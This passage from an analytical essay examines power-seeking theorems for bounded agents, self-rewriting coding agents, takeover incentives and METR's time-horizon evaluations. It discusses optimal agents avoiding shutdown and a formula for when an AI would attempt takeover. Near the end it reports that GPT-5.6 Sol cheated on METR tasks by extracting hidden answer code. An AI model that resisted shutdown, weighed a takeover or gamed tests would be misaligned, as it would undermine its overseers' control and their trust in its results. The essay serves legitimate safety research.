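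How much the loss matters depends on whose discount rate is right. If the future matters as little as γ implies, the agent with two buttons loses less than 0.01 in total, which is negligible. But designers may have chosen a low γ only because planning far ahead took too much computation, in which case they would still care about what happens after step 67.

None of this limits how much a bounded agent might gain. An agent that starts within ε of the best total can gain at most ε by improving itself, so the theorem describes agents with almost nothing to gain. A weak agent could gain far more, but the bound does little to limit its losses. If its initial error already equals the cap, the bound allows a loss of any size.

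### Getting better at improving

An improvement may also make the next improvement easier. Sunehag makes this idea precise using the least work a system needs to reach a given level of performance, the same quantity that defines grasp. The task is now to produce a better version of the system. A system in state $r_t$ helps to produce a successor in state $r_{t+1}$, and there is *positive recursive gain* if the successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work:

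$$w_{r_{t+1}}^{\Delta,q}(\lambda)<w_{r_t}^{\Delta,q}(\lambda).$$

Here Δ marks the task of improving the system, *q* is the size of the improvement, and λ limits the outside information the system may receive. The successor also shows a gain if it can make a larger improvement than its producer could with the same work and information. Sunehag calls a system's development *recursive improvement* if such gains continue over several generations while the methods of evaluation and of counting work stay the same.

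The producer must contribute to the successor, so a part of the producer gets no credit if changing it would have made no difference to how the successor came about. The evaluation must also compare each new system with the one that produced it. Suppose a system solves 20% of a set of tasks and its successor solves 29%. The successor needs only a small change to reach 30%, which would have been much harder for its producer, but this doesn't make the successor better at producing improvements. A fairer test would measure whether each system can raise its own score by the same amount.

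In one of Sunehag's examples, a program searches an unordered catalogue for particular words and keeps any groups it divides the entries into along the way. Later searches can start from a group that an earlier search set aside, so each round of improvement takes less work than the last. Undoing the first division made in a round removes the saving in the next round, which confirms that the saving came from the program's earlier work.

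Gains of a fixed size can't continue forever. If an improvement takes *w* steps of work and every generation reduces that number by at least one, there can be at most *w* − 1 reductions. A longer sequence of gains requires larger improvements or a change in the information the system receives.

Progress can speed up without any recursive gain. Suppose each new version of a product takes 50% more work than the last, but its makers can do twice as much work per month each time. If the first version takes a month, the second takes 0.75 months, the third 0.56 and the fourth 0.42, even though the fourth needs more than three times as much work as the first. Sunehag cites research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that found effort rising in this way across a range of industries, products and firms. Faster releases may therefore reflect more workers, more computers or better sharing of results.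 One has to measure the work that goes into each version to find out whether the systems themselves have become better at producing improvements.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Coding agents are the most direct experimental test of these ideas. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads, writes and runs code. Its own tools and instructions are also code, so it can edit them.

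An older proposal, Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice. For example, a new testing tool might help an agent or confuse it, depending on how the underlying model was trained. Their system tries each change and measures the result instead:

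1. Start an archive with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files.
2. Pick a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring so far.
3. Let the parent examine records of its own attempts at test tasks, propose a new feature and add it to its own code.
4. Test the new agent on coding tasks, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.
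5. Return to step 2.

After 80 rounds, success on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, success rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the new agents had better editing tools and ways of handling long inputs.

If we treat each task as a goal with a reward of 1 for solving it, these scores estimate suboptimal POWER at γ = 1, so the gain is a gain in power, though over a narrow range of goals. The gain is also too large to come only from picking the luckiest of many agents. If 80 agents each had a 20% chance of solving any task, the luckiest would score about 27% on a 200-task test.

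Zhang and colleagues compared the system with two restricted versions. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements to the agents couldn't help with later modifications. In the other, there was no archive, and each new agent was built from the latest one. The full system did better than both. The first comparison matters more here because it suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements. But it doesn't quite test Sunehag's criterion, because it compares the results of the two procedures, not the work each improvement took.

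The archive also protects the system from the kind of decline that Tětek and colleagues describe. In their model, a bad successor takes full control and chooses the next policy, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine it is only one entry in the archive, and a later round can return to an earlier agent. The procedure that picks parents and maintains the archive is fixed, so no agent can damage it.

That safeguard also limits how far the system can improve itself. The agents can't change the procedure that selects them or retrain the language model they run on. Zhang and colleagues leave both to future work. They also assume that an agent that scores higher on coding tests is better at modifying itself. This is plausible, because modifying the agent is a coding task, but a benchmark of small repairs may not test the judgement needed to choose a good modification.

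Several later systems change how the search works. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine picks agents by both their own scores and their descendants' performance, since a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. Group-Evolving Agents combine changes from different branches of the family tree. The Red Queen Gödel Machine adds a reviewing agent that gives early feedback on each task and evolves alongside the coding agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a task.

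In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) change the evidence an agent uses when it rewrites itself. Earlier systems typically showed the agent one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show the agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, which helps it distinguish a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. It can also show how an agent from a different branch handled the same task.

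With the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this raised the success rate on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. The model did not change, so many of its original failures were due to the tools and procedures around it. When Liu and colleagues ran the evolved agent with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it scored 96.9%. They also report that the agent with Qwen outscored GPT-5, which has about 117 times as many parameters according to an outside estimate of its size. One result in their comparison comes from only 60 tasks, where a score near 90% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

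Liu and colleagues explain their method with a simple mathematical model, which also shows how hard it is to recognise recursive gain. An agent has *L* components, of which *d* are faulty, and a task succeeds only if all *k* components it uses are sound. The success rate is

$$\Big(\frac{L-d}{L}\Big)^k.$$

Suppose an agent has 20 components, 5 of them faulty, and each task uses 4 components. The agent succeeds 32% of the time. In each repair attempt, it picks at random one of the four components used in a failed task and fixes it if it is faulty, without ever breaking a sound one. The chosen component is initially faulty with probability 0.37, so the first repair takes about 2.7 attempts on average and raises the success rate by 9 percentage points. When only one faulty component is left, the probability is 0.27 and the repair takes about 3.7 attempts, but it raises the success rate by 19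 points.

If a comparable improvement means repairing one fault, each improvement takes more work than the last, and there is no recursive gain. If it means an equal increase in the success rate, each improvement takes fewer attempts, because the average gain per attempt rises from 3.4 points to 5, even though the agent's method of finding and fixing faults hasn't improved. An accelerating benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a system is getting better at improving itself. A comparison with a fixed modifying agent, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, is stronger evidence because it varies which agent does the modifying.

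Benchmark scores also have a ceiling, so an agent that solves 93.3% of Polyglot can gain at most 6.7 more percentage points there, however much its abilities grow. The designers select agents by their scores on particular tasks, so an agent could improve on those while getting worse at others. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the features their system discovered also helped with other models, benchmarks and tasks. This makes a purely narrow gain less likely, but all the tests they describe involve coding.

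### Human and machine work

Companies that develop AI also use coding and research agents to build the next generation of models. This goes further than rewriting an agent's tools because it produces a newly trained model, but people still do part of the work.

Sunehag therefore counts human and machine work separately. If an improvement needs *h* hours of human work and *m* units of computation, and the project can supply them at rates $\theta_{\text{hum}}$ and $\theta_{\text{mach}}$ per day, it takes at least

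$$\max\!\Big(\frac{h}{\theta_{\text{hum}}},\;\frac{m}{\theta_{\text{mach}}}\Big)$$

days. Suppose a team can supply 10 hours of human work and 500 units of computation a day. An improvement that needs 100 hours and 1,000 units takes at least 10 days. If agents take over much of the work, so that a similar improvement needs 40 hours and 3,000 units, it could take 6 days. Progress is faster and people do less, but the computation has tripled. Computation is now the bottleneck, so reducing the human work further wouldn't save any time.

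The minimum is achievable only if people and machines can work at the same time. If researchers have to wait for an experiment to finish before they can plan the next one, the two times partly add together. If people and machines can never work at the same time, the first improvement takes 12 days and the second takes 10, so automation saves two days instead of four.

Whether this amounts to recursive gain depends on how we measure the resources used. The second improvement takes much less human work than the first but three times as much computation. To combine these into a single total, we would have to decide how much computation equals an hour of a researcher's time, and someone who chose a different rate could reach the opposite conclusion.

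There is clear evidence that the amount of work is growing. Sunehag cites a report from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, that it recorded 7.38 billion changes in September 2026, more than five times the total a year earlier. Sunehag connects this growth with closer collaboration between programmers and coding agents. Some of this code becomes training data for later models. Scale AI reported in February 2026 that nearly half of its new model-training projects involved environments in which agents practise tasks and receive rewards.

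These figures could be part of a feedback loop in which better models help produce more training material, which leads to better models. But they measure the quantity of activity, not how much work each improvement takes. A fivefold increase in recorded changes is equally consistent with each improvement taking less work and with each taking more work while more people and machines contribute.

They also describe a large system that includes laboratories, their suppliers and programmers elsewhere. That system gains power if it becomes better at producing models, but this isn't the same as a single agent increasing its own power. An agent that writes most of the code for its successor may still depend on people to choose the experiments, supply the computers and decide whether to train the successor. Power that depends on their cooperation belongs to the whole group and not to the agent alone,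 as in the example of the colleague who knows the code to the safe.

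## Do bounded agents tend to seek power?

An agent that could gain power by moving, learning or rewriting itself may still choose not to. We can ask how often an optimal agent picks the action that leads to higher POWER. For a bounded agent, we also have to ask how often it picks the action that leads to higher suboptimal POWER, which may be a different action.

In the environment with five end states, the left junction leads to A and B, and the right junction leads to C, D and E. If the end states' rewards are independent and identically distributed, and γ = 1, each end state is equally likely to be the best. The fully informed agent goes right when the best is C, D or E, so it goes right for 3/5 of goals. The partly informed agent chooses among A, B and E, so it goes left for 2/3 of goals. These frequencies follow from counting end states, though Turner and colleagues do not give them.

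For most goals, the partly informed agent goes left, where its suboptimal POWER is higher, even though POWER is higher on the right. It does so because it doesn't know what it is passing up, so an observer would be wrong to infer that it is averse to power. If someone tells it how to reach C and D, it switches from left to right for 4/15 of goals and never switches the other way.

### What optimal agents tend to do

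Turner and colleagues' theorem compares two actions by the futures they make available. Suppose that relabelling the states can turn the set of futures available after the first action into a subset of those available after the second, and that the agent can reach these futures only through these two actions. Then, for any discount rate and any goal distribution, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards make the second action more likely to be optimal than the first as make it less likely.

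In the five-state environment, the proof swaps A's reward with C's, B's with D's, and the left junction's with the right junction's. If going left was strictly better for the fully informed agent before the swap, going right is strictly better afterwards, because the right side now has all the rewards that made the left side better. Every goal that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so goals that favour left can't be a majority.

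Few environments contain such exact copies. If one corridor is slippery and its counterpart isn't, no relabelling turns one into the other. At γ = 1 the requirements are weaker, because only the states the agent can end up in matter. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can settle in several different states, it tends not to settle in any particular one. A robot that could idle anywhere in a room probably won't idle at the exact centre, though it may pass through it.

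Shutdown is different if the model represents it as a state the agent can't leave. An optimal agent then avoids it for most goals. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, moving into a nearby ghost ends the game on one screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other lasting outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though most of them don't resemble the game's usual score.

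But Turner and colleagues' counterexample in the first section shows that the action leading to more POWER isn't always the one most goals favour. An example with a porch and a hallway gives the same numbers. A visitor on the street can step onto the porch or go directly into the hallway. From the porch, the visitor can stay there for good or walk into the hallway. The hallway leads to two rooms, and the visitor must settle in one of them.

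The porch gives access to three lasting places and the hallway to two, so their POWER at γ = 1 is 3/4 and 2/3 respectively. But a visitor who likes one of the rooms best has no reason to spend a step on the porch. When γ is very close to 1, going to the porch is best for about a third of goals, and going straight to the hallway is best for the rest. The choice with more POWER can be best less often because POWER averages the gain under each goal, while frequency only counts the goals for which a choice is best.

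An optimal agent is a special case of an agent described by *pol*, so this example also rules out a general law that agents usually choose whatever raises their suboptimal POWER. Any such law needs assumptions about both the environment and the agent.

### Rules that can be retargeted

The swapping argument doesn't require optimal choices. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended it to any *retargetable* decision rule, meaning one we can redirect to other outcomes by changing its goal parameters. These parameters could be a utility function, the rewards used in training, or a number the rule takes as input.

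Let *X* and *Y* be two sets of outcomes, and let *f*(*X*|θ) be the probability that the rule picks an outcome in *X* when its parameters are θ. The argument has four steps:

1. List every rearrangement of θ, such as every way of assigning the same utilities to different outcomes.
2. For each rearrangement that makes the rule favour *X*, find *n* swaps that each make it favour *Y* instead.
3. Check that the swaps lead to permitted parameters and that no two of them ever lead to the same rearrangement.
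4. Count the rearrangements on each side.

Each rearrangement that favours *X* then comes with *n* of its own that favour *Y*, so

$$\#\{\theta': f(Y|\theta')>f(X|\theta')\}\;\ge\;n\cdot\#\{\theta': f(X|\theta')>f(Y|\theta')\}.$$

For the partly informed agent, let *X* contain only E and let *Y* contain A and B. Suppose the three rewards are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to assign them, and E gets the 0.9 in two of them. Swapping E's reward with A's turns these two into the two assignments where A is best, and swapping E's reward with B's gives the two where B is best. So the agent goes left in four assignments and right in two.

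In general, if *Y* contains *n* separate copies of *X*, we can swap *X* with each copy in turn. A rule that depends only on the outcomes' utilities then favours *Y* in at least *n*/(*n*+1) of the rearrangements that aren't ties. This bound can understate the tendency because *n* is a whole number. The three end states on the right contain only one complete copy of the two on the left, so the theorem guarantees only that the fully informed agent prefers the right in at least 1/2 of these rearrangements, while direct counting gives 3/5.

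Turner and Tadepalli prove that any rule is retargetable if it depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. This includes rules that pick the best outcome or the worst. It also includes *satisficers*, which pick at random among outcomes that are good enough; *quantilizers*, which pick at random from some top fraction of their plans; and Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose better options exponentially more often. Choosing among outcomes at random also counts, because it favours the larger set whatever the parameters are. The theorem doesn't cover a rule that always picks the same outcome from the smaller set.

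### Choosing from a larger set without gaining power

The theorem is about which outcomes a rule picks and doesn't involve suboptimal POWER. Turner and Tadepalli say that a trained agent seeks power when it moves to states with high average *optimal* value, which is essentially POWER. They connect the theorem to power-seeking by observing that states with more POWER generally lead to larger sets of outcomes. This connection fails for the partly informed agent, which is retargetable from E to A and B and goes left for most goals, even though the left junction has less POWER.

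Replacing POWER with suboptimal POWER doesn't fully repair the connection. Suppose four agents each know how to reach only A, B and E, and rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Their decision rules treat the three end states alike, so each agent goes left two thirds of the time, averaged over goals.

| Decision rule | Frequency of going left | Suboptimal POWER, left junction | Suboptimal POWER, right junction |
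|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best outcome | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 1/2, or among all if there are none | 2/3 | 5/8 | 1/2 |
| Picks any outcome at random | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Picks the worst outcome | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first two agents tend to go where they have more suboptimal POWER. The third has equal suboptimal POWER at the junctions. The fourth usually goes where it has less, because a second exit gives it another chance to pick something bad. Retargetability therefore isn't enough to show that an agent tends to seek suboptimal POWER.

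The connection holds for an agent that always picks the best policy it knows about, if it is right about where its known actions lead. As in the second section, we can treat such an agent as optimal in a smaller environment that contains only the actions it knows. Turner and colleagues' theorem applies there, with the same conditions about copies. A theorem for less competent agents would need some other assumption about how well they use extra options, such as that adding an option never lowers their average result.

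### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply their theory to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. They analyze the game mathematically and run no new training experiments.

They first consider only the opening move. Because the player has five actions, a rule that rewards actions directly avoids "down" in at least four times as many rearrangements as it chooses it. They prove the same for a simple learning algorithm that tries actions, records their rewards and then picks the one that looks best. But if "down" were the only move that avoided death, a rule aimed at later outcomes would usually choose it, because it leaves far more outcomes reachable. Whether an agent tends to stay alive therefore depends on whether its parameters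 rank actions or consequences.

Next, they consider the screen that the player sees after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player leaves the first room, so an agent that could bring about the best-ranked screen would leave for the great majority of rankings. Finding that screen by exhaustive search would mean examining up to 5¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁹⁹) sequences of actions, which no bounded agent could do.

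As a realistic example, Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent trained with a reward for the items it holds at the end, with one weight for each kind of item. The training algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room under any weights, so changing them can't redirect the agent. They then imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and find a sword. If the agent stays in the first room for the key, the key must have a higher weight than the sword, and swapping the two weights makes the agent leave to get the sword.

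This step is not fully rigorous. The inventories listed as available outside the room include one with both a sword and a key, which is better than a key alone whenever both weights are positive. An agent that could find it would leave without any exchange of weights. The conclusion still holds, since such an agent leaves even more often, but the example no longer shows redirection.

Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an exploration algorithm, to be more retargetable still, and they speculate that more capable algorithms are generally more retargetable. A bounded agent that can't discover how to stay active against its designers' wishes won't do so under any reward function, but as its abilities grow, more reward functions may lead it to do so. Turner and Tadepalli think this limitation was why training agents was not yet dangerous in 2022. Their argument implies that the tendency will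 grow with capability, but we can't infer from it how fast. It also doesn't apply if the agent's goals are good or its decision procedure isn't retargetable.

They also conjecture that if an algorithm gets closer to a retargetable rule as it runs, it will show the same tendencies after some finite time. Even if this is true, that time may be too long to matter. In the five-state environment, a learner that eventually finds every action will end up going right for most goals, but for as long as anyone could run it, it will almost certainly go left for most goals.

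### Is it a mistake to start from optimal policies?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, put a more basic objection to Turner in an online exchange. He argued that the optimal policy in anything like the real world is impossibly complex, would take infinite computation to find, and is more like a sheet of correct answers than a skill. The best possible human at reproducing might be born already knowing an enormous amount, but that doesn't help us predict what people do. Ngo also knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, yet could confidently say that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world.

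Turner replied that optimal agents are a simplified first case, and that researchers can ask which results carry over. He also argued that optimal agents help rule things out. Someone who can't predict Garry Kasparov's opening move can still be confident that Kasparov won't let a novice checkmate him in two moves. Similarly, if people can see that avoiding shutdown serves most goals, a much more intelligent agent should see it too. Turner contrasted this with the bad inference that an agent will become a god because some convoluted series of actions would make it one.

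These two inferences differ in whether the agent could find the policy. Avoiding shutdown is like going to A or B, which the agent soon discovers, while the route to godhood is like C. In the same exchange, Turner proposed replacing the optimal policy with whatever policy a given algorithm returns and averaging its results over goals, which is very close to suboptimal POWER. This answers Ngo's complaint about the definition, but it doesn't provide the missing predictions, because someone still has to determine what the algorithm can find.

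Ngo's other objection is that a randomly initialised neural network trained on a random reward function might get stuck early and never form long-term plans. Even a capable network might learn rules of conduct instead of goals about outcomes. Counting reward functions doesn't measure how often either happens.

Turner later conceded that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and called his failure to listen a serious error. He also criticised his original paper for treating the reward function as what a trained agent tries to maximise. Reward changes the network during training, but the resulting agent may pursue something else, as Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote. Turner still thought the theorems informative about agents that choose plans by ranking outcomes they represent internally. For such an agent, the relevant outcomes are those it represents and knows how to reach,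 which may be far fewer than the environment permits.

### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even correct theorems leave most of the argument for catastrophe unsupported. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. For example, money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

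His first objection to the theorems is that they mainly concern avoiding shutdown. An agent could resist shutdown without trying to disempower anyone, and it could seek POWER to benefit humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but don't prove it. Tarsney agrees that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept anyone else's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when they want different things and won't defer to one another.

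Bounded agents may also need each other more. An agent that depends on people for a skill or a piece of information loses power if it disempowers them. For example, an agent that drives away the colleague who knows the code to a safe can no longer open the safe. But this protects people only while the agent needs their help and knows that it does.

Thorstad's second objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. The counting argument now implies that most agents will choose to enter. If there are two other lasting outcomes and rewards are independent, an agent chooses a single shutdown state for a third of goals, but chooses a Dreamland with 98 states for 98% of them. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make agents safe. If it is wrong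 because a sensible agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, the number of states isn't a good guide to what agents will do.

A bounded agent may know only a few of the dream states, or be unable to tell them apart, so the extra ones don't affect its choice. Counting only outcomes that the agent can find and distinguish removes some arbitrary divisions. But the objection remains, because an agent that can easily tell 17 sheep from 18 may still not care how many it counts.

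The third objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other outcome at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of these values would make it avoid shutdown, but that matters only if training could easily have produced one of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doubts that a slightly different upbringing would have swapped the two numbers. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of bad rearrangements without making him more dangerous.

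This seems to be the most serious of the three objections, and it applies just as much to retargetable agents. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, like the earlier ones, counts all rearrangements equally, however likely they are. But it applies to training settings as well as to the agent's final goals, so it can support a warning that small changes in training might have large effects. To turn the warning into a probability, we would need to know which settings developers choose and which goals result.

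Thorstad's evidence that training tends to produce decent goals is also limited. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan when someone described it, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system will act when it has tools and a task. The next section examines how systems act under those conditions.

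### When power doesn't rank the options

Tarsney wrote his 2025 paper before Thorstad's, in response to earlier scepticism that included a previous paper by Thorstad on the same theorems. He defends the claim that power is useful for most goals, without assuming that goals take the form of rewards added up over time. Each strategy in his decision trees produces a *lottery*, a probability distribution over final outcomes. His only assumptions about the outcomes' utilities are that no outcome is special in advance, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent to everything.

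Suppose one option makes available every lottery that another does, and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the option with the larger set of lotteries, if it settles ties at random. The extra lottery never makes that option worse, and it is the best one under some utility functions. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses the larger set, because it can improve slightly on its favorite lottery in the smaller set by moving some probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

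An agent in the second situation would also accept some risk to get the larger set. Tarsney thinks this partly supports the idea that survival, information and all-purpose resources are useful for most goals, since each tends to enlarge the set of lotteries. But real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so one set rarely contains the other.

Relabelling outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do, makes more options comparable. If the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the larger set. It is strictly more likely to do so if the copy lies in the larger set's interior.

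Tarsney then proves that no notion of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which one such agents favour. Suppose there are ten outcomes. The first option lets the agent eliminate any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/4 and leaves the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes all the others equally prefers the first option, which gives it a success rate of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a success rate of 1/4 instead of 1/9.

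POWER ranks these options only after someone chooses a goal distribution. With independent uniform rewards, the first option averages 6/11, or about 0.55, and the second averages 25/44, or about 0.57. The order would reverse if most agents in the distribution were easy to please.

Counting rearrangements doesn't always produce an order either. Suppose a goal has three rearrangements, in which option A scores 1, 2 and 3, option B scores 3, 1 and 2, and option C scores 2, 3 and 1. A beats B in two of the three rearrangements, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. This is the voting paradox, and it means that "most goals favour it" can form a cycle.

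Tarsney's proofs assume that agents maximise expected utility. They extend to a bounded agent that can randomise between the lotteries it knows how to produce and always picks the best one, if we compare options by their sets of known lotteries. This changes which options count as powerful. For example, a library of useful books adds no power for someone who will never learn to read them. The agent must also correctly predict what it will be able to do later, because it makes its first choice based on the power it believes each option will give it.

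Tarsney concludes that power predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power would serve nearly every goal, however the goal distributes utility across outcomes. Power predicts behaviour much less well in a world with many competing agents, where seeking it is risky and rules out other things the agent wants. Bounded agents are more often in the second situation, because an agent that could dominate with optimal play may have no realistic chance of doing so with the policies it knows.

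### How the chance of success changes the incentive

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers an AI system deciding whether to try to take over the world, and argues that the classic case for expecting it to try assumes that success would be easy. Before incentives matter, the system must be able to plan, follow its plan consistently, and care about outcomes far enough ahead to benefit from a takeover. It must also think of the plan. A sensible agent fetching coffee doesn't consider world domination because the idea isn't worth its time. A bounded agent may also overlook a plan it would otherwise have chosen.

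If the agent does consider the plan, its choice depends on how much it values success, how much it dislikes failure, and how good its best alternative is. It may also object to what it would have to do along the way. Let *S* be the value of a successful attempt after subtracting anything it dislikes about the means, *F* the value of a failed one, and *N* the value of the best alternative. An agent that maximises expected value makes the attempt if its probability of success *p* satisfies

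$$pS+(1-p)F>N,\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{N-F}{S-F}.$$

With *S* = 1, *F* = 0 and *N* = 0.9, the agent needs a better than 90% chance of success. If the best alternative is worth only 0.2, it needs a better than 20% chance. A takeover might also destroy much of what the agent wanted to control, which lowers *S*. Carlsmith concludes that an agent which could take over easily and in many ways has far fewer reasons to hold back than one with a single risky plan.

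A small example shows how this affects the share of goals that favour seeking power. Suppose an agent can stay in its present room permanently or try to reach the landing, which leads to two other rooms. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and failure is worth 0 under every goal. With γ = 1 and uniform rewards for the three rooms, the attempt is worthwhile when the present room's reward is less than *p* times the higher reward of the other two. This holds for 2*p*/3 of goals, which is 60% at *p* = 0.9 but under 7% at *p* = 0.1. The share falls to *p*/2 if the agent expects to choose between the two rooms at random.

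Carlsmith assumes that the agent judges its chances of success reasonably well, but a bounded agent may not. If the real chance is 0.1 but the agent believes it is 0.9, it makes the attempt for 60% of goals, and its suboptimal POWER is about 0.34, compared with 0.50 if it judged correctly. An overconfident agent can therefore seek power often and have less of it as a result, and its failed attempts may still harm others.

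## What do tests of AI systems reveal about their power?

Testers can set an AI system tasks and record the results to estimate how likely it is to achieve a goal. As with the coding agents in the sixth section, the average success rate resembles an estimate of suboptimal POWER at γ = 1. The set of tasks stands in for the goal distribution. The model with its prompt and tools stands in for *pol*, because together they turn each instruction into a course of action. This is an interpretation, since testers don't usually describe their scores this way. It fails in two places.

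The definition of suboptimal POWER draws goals from a stated probability distribution. Test designers instead choose tasks that they can write down, that people can finish and that a computer can mark, so a system's average score depends on their choices. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for agents working alone of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. The average is 46% if the three kinds of job have equal weight, but 69% if eight jobs in ten are monitoring and the other two kinds are equally common.

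The mix of tasks can also change which system scores higher. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on a general capabilities index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167.

Second, the definition compares different goals from the same starting state, but each test task usually has its own starting state, such as a folder containing a particular broken program. One could put every folder on a single machine and vary only the instruction. The score would then measure the system's power on that machine, which might be much less than its power on a machine with internet access.

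### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoids a single average by sorting its tasks by difficulty. Its measure, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced, is the *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task that a system completes half the time, where a task's length is the time a human expert needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

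1. Pay skilled people to attempt the tasks, and take the geometric mean of their successful times. Where reliable times are missing, use experts' estimates or times from quality checks.
2. Connect the model to a *scaffold*, a program that gives it tools and manages its interaction with the task, and run it six times on each task.
3. Check the runs for cheating.
4. Fit a logistic curve that predicts the probability of success from the logarithm of the human time.
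5. Find the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

If *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls, the curve is

$$P(\text{success on a task of length }t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}.$$

On METR's original task suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a *b* of about 0.58, so the curve predicts 71% success on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks. The predicted success rate averages 73% over tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 16 hours, and 53% if tasks under an hour are excluded.

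The success rate to require depends on how much harm a failure would do. A 50% horizon is informative for someone who can check each result and throw away the bad ones, but much less so for a plan with several steps that all have to work. If a plan has five independent steps and each succeeds 50% of the time, the whole plan succeeds only 3% of the time, compared with 33% if each step succeeds 80% of the time.

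Progress also looks different at the two rates. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5 therefore more than doubled the first figure but added only two minutes to the second. The two models' fitted curves cross at about 20 minutes. On shorter tasks GPT-5 is ahead, but by far too little to count as a real difference.

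The 50% figure combines tasks that a model always fails with tasks that it sometimes fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks and someone can recognise a correct answer, five attempts at each task would raise its success rate from 50% to only 66%. If every attempt at every task were a coin toss, five attempts would raise it to 97%.

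A horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, so it doesn't show an agent's work budget or how long the agent can work by itself. METR's agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. Someone familiar with the project might need much less.

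These human times are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast systems are improving than of what any one system can do.

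### How to score a cheat

The result can depend even more on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

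| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

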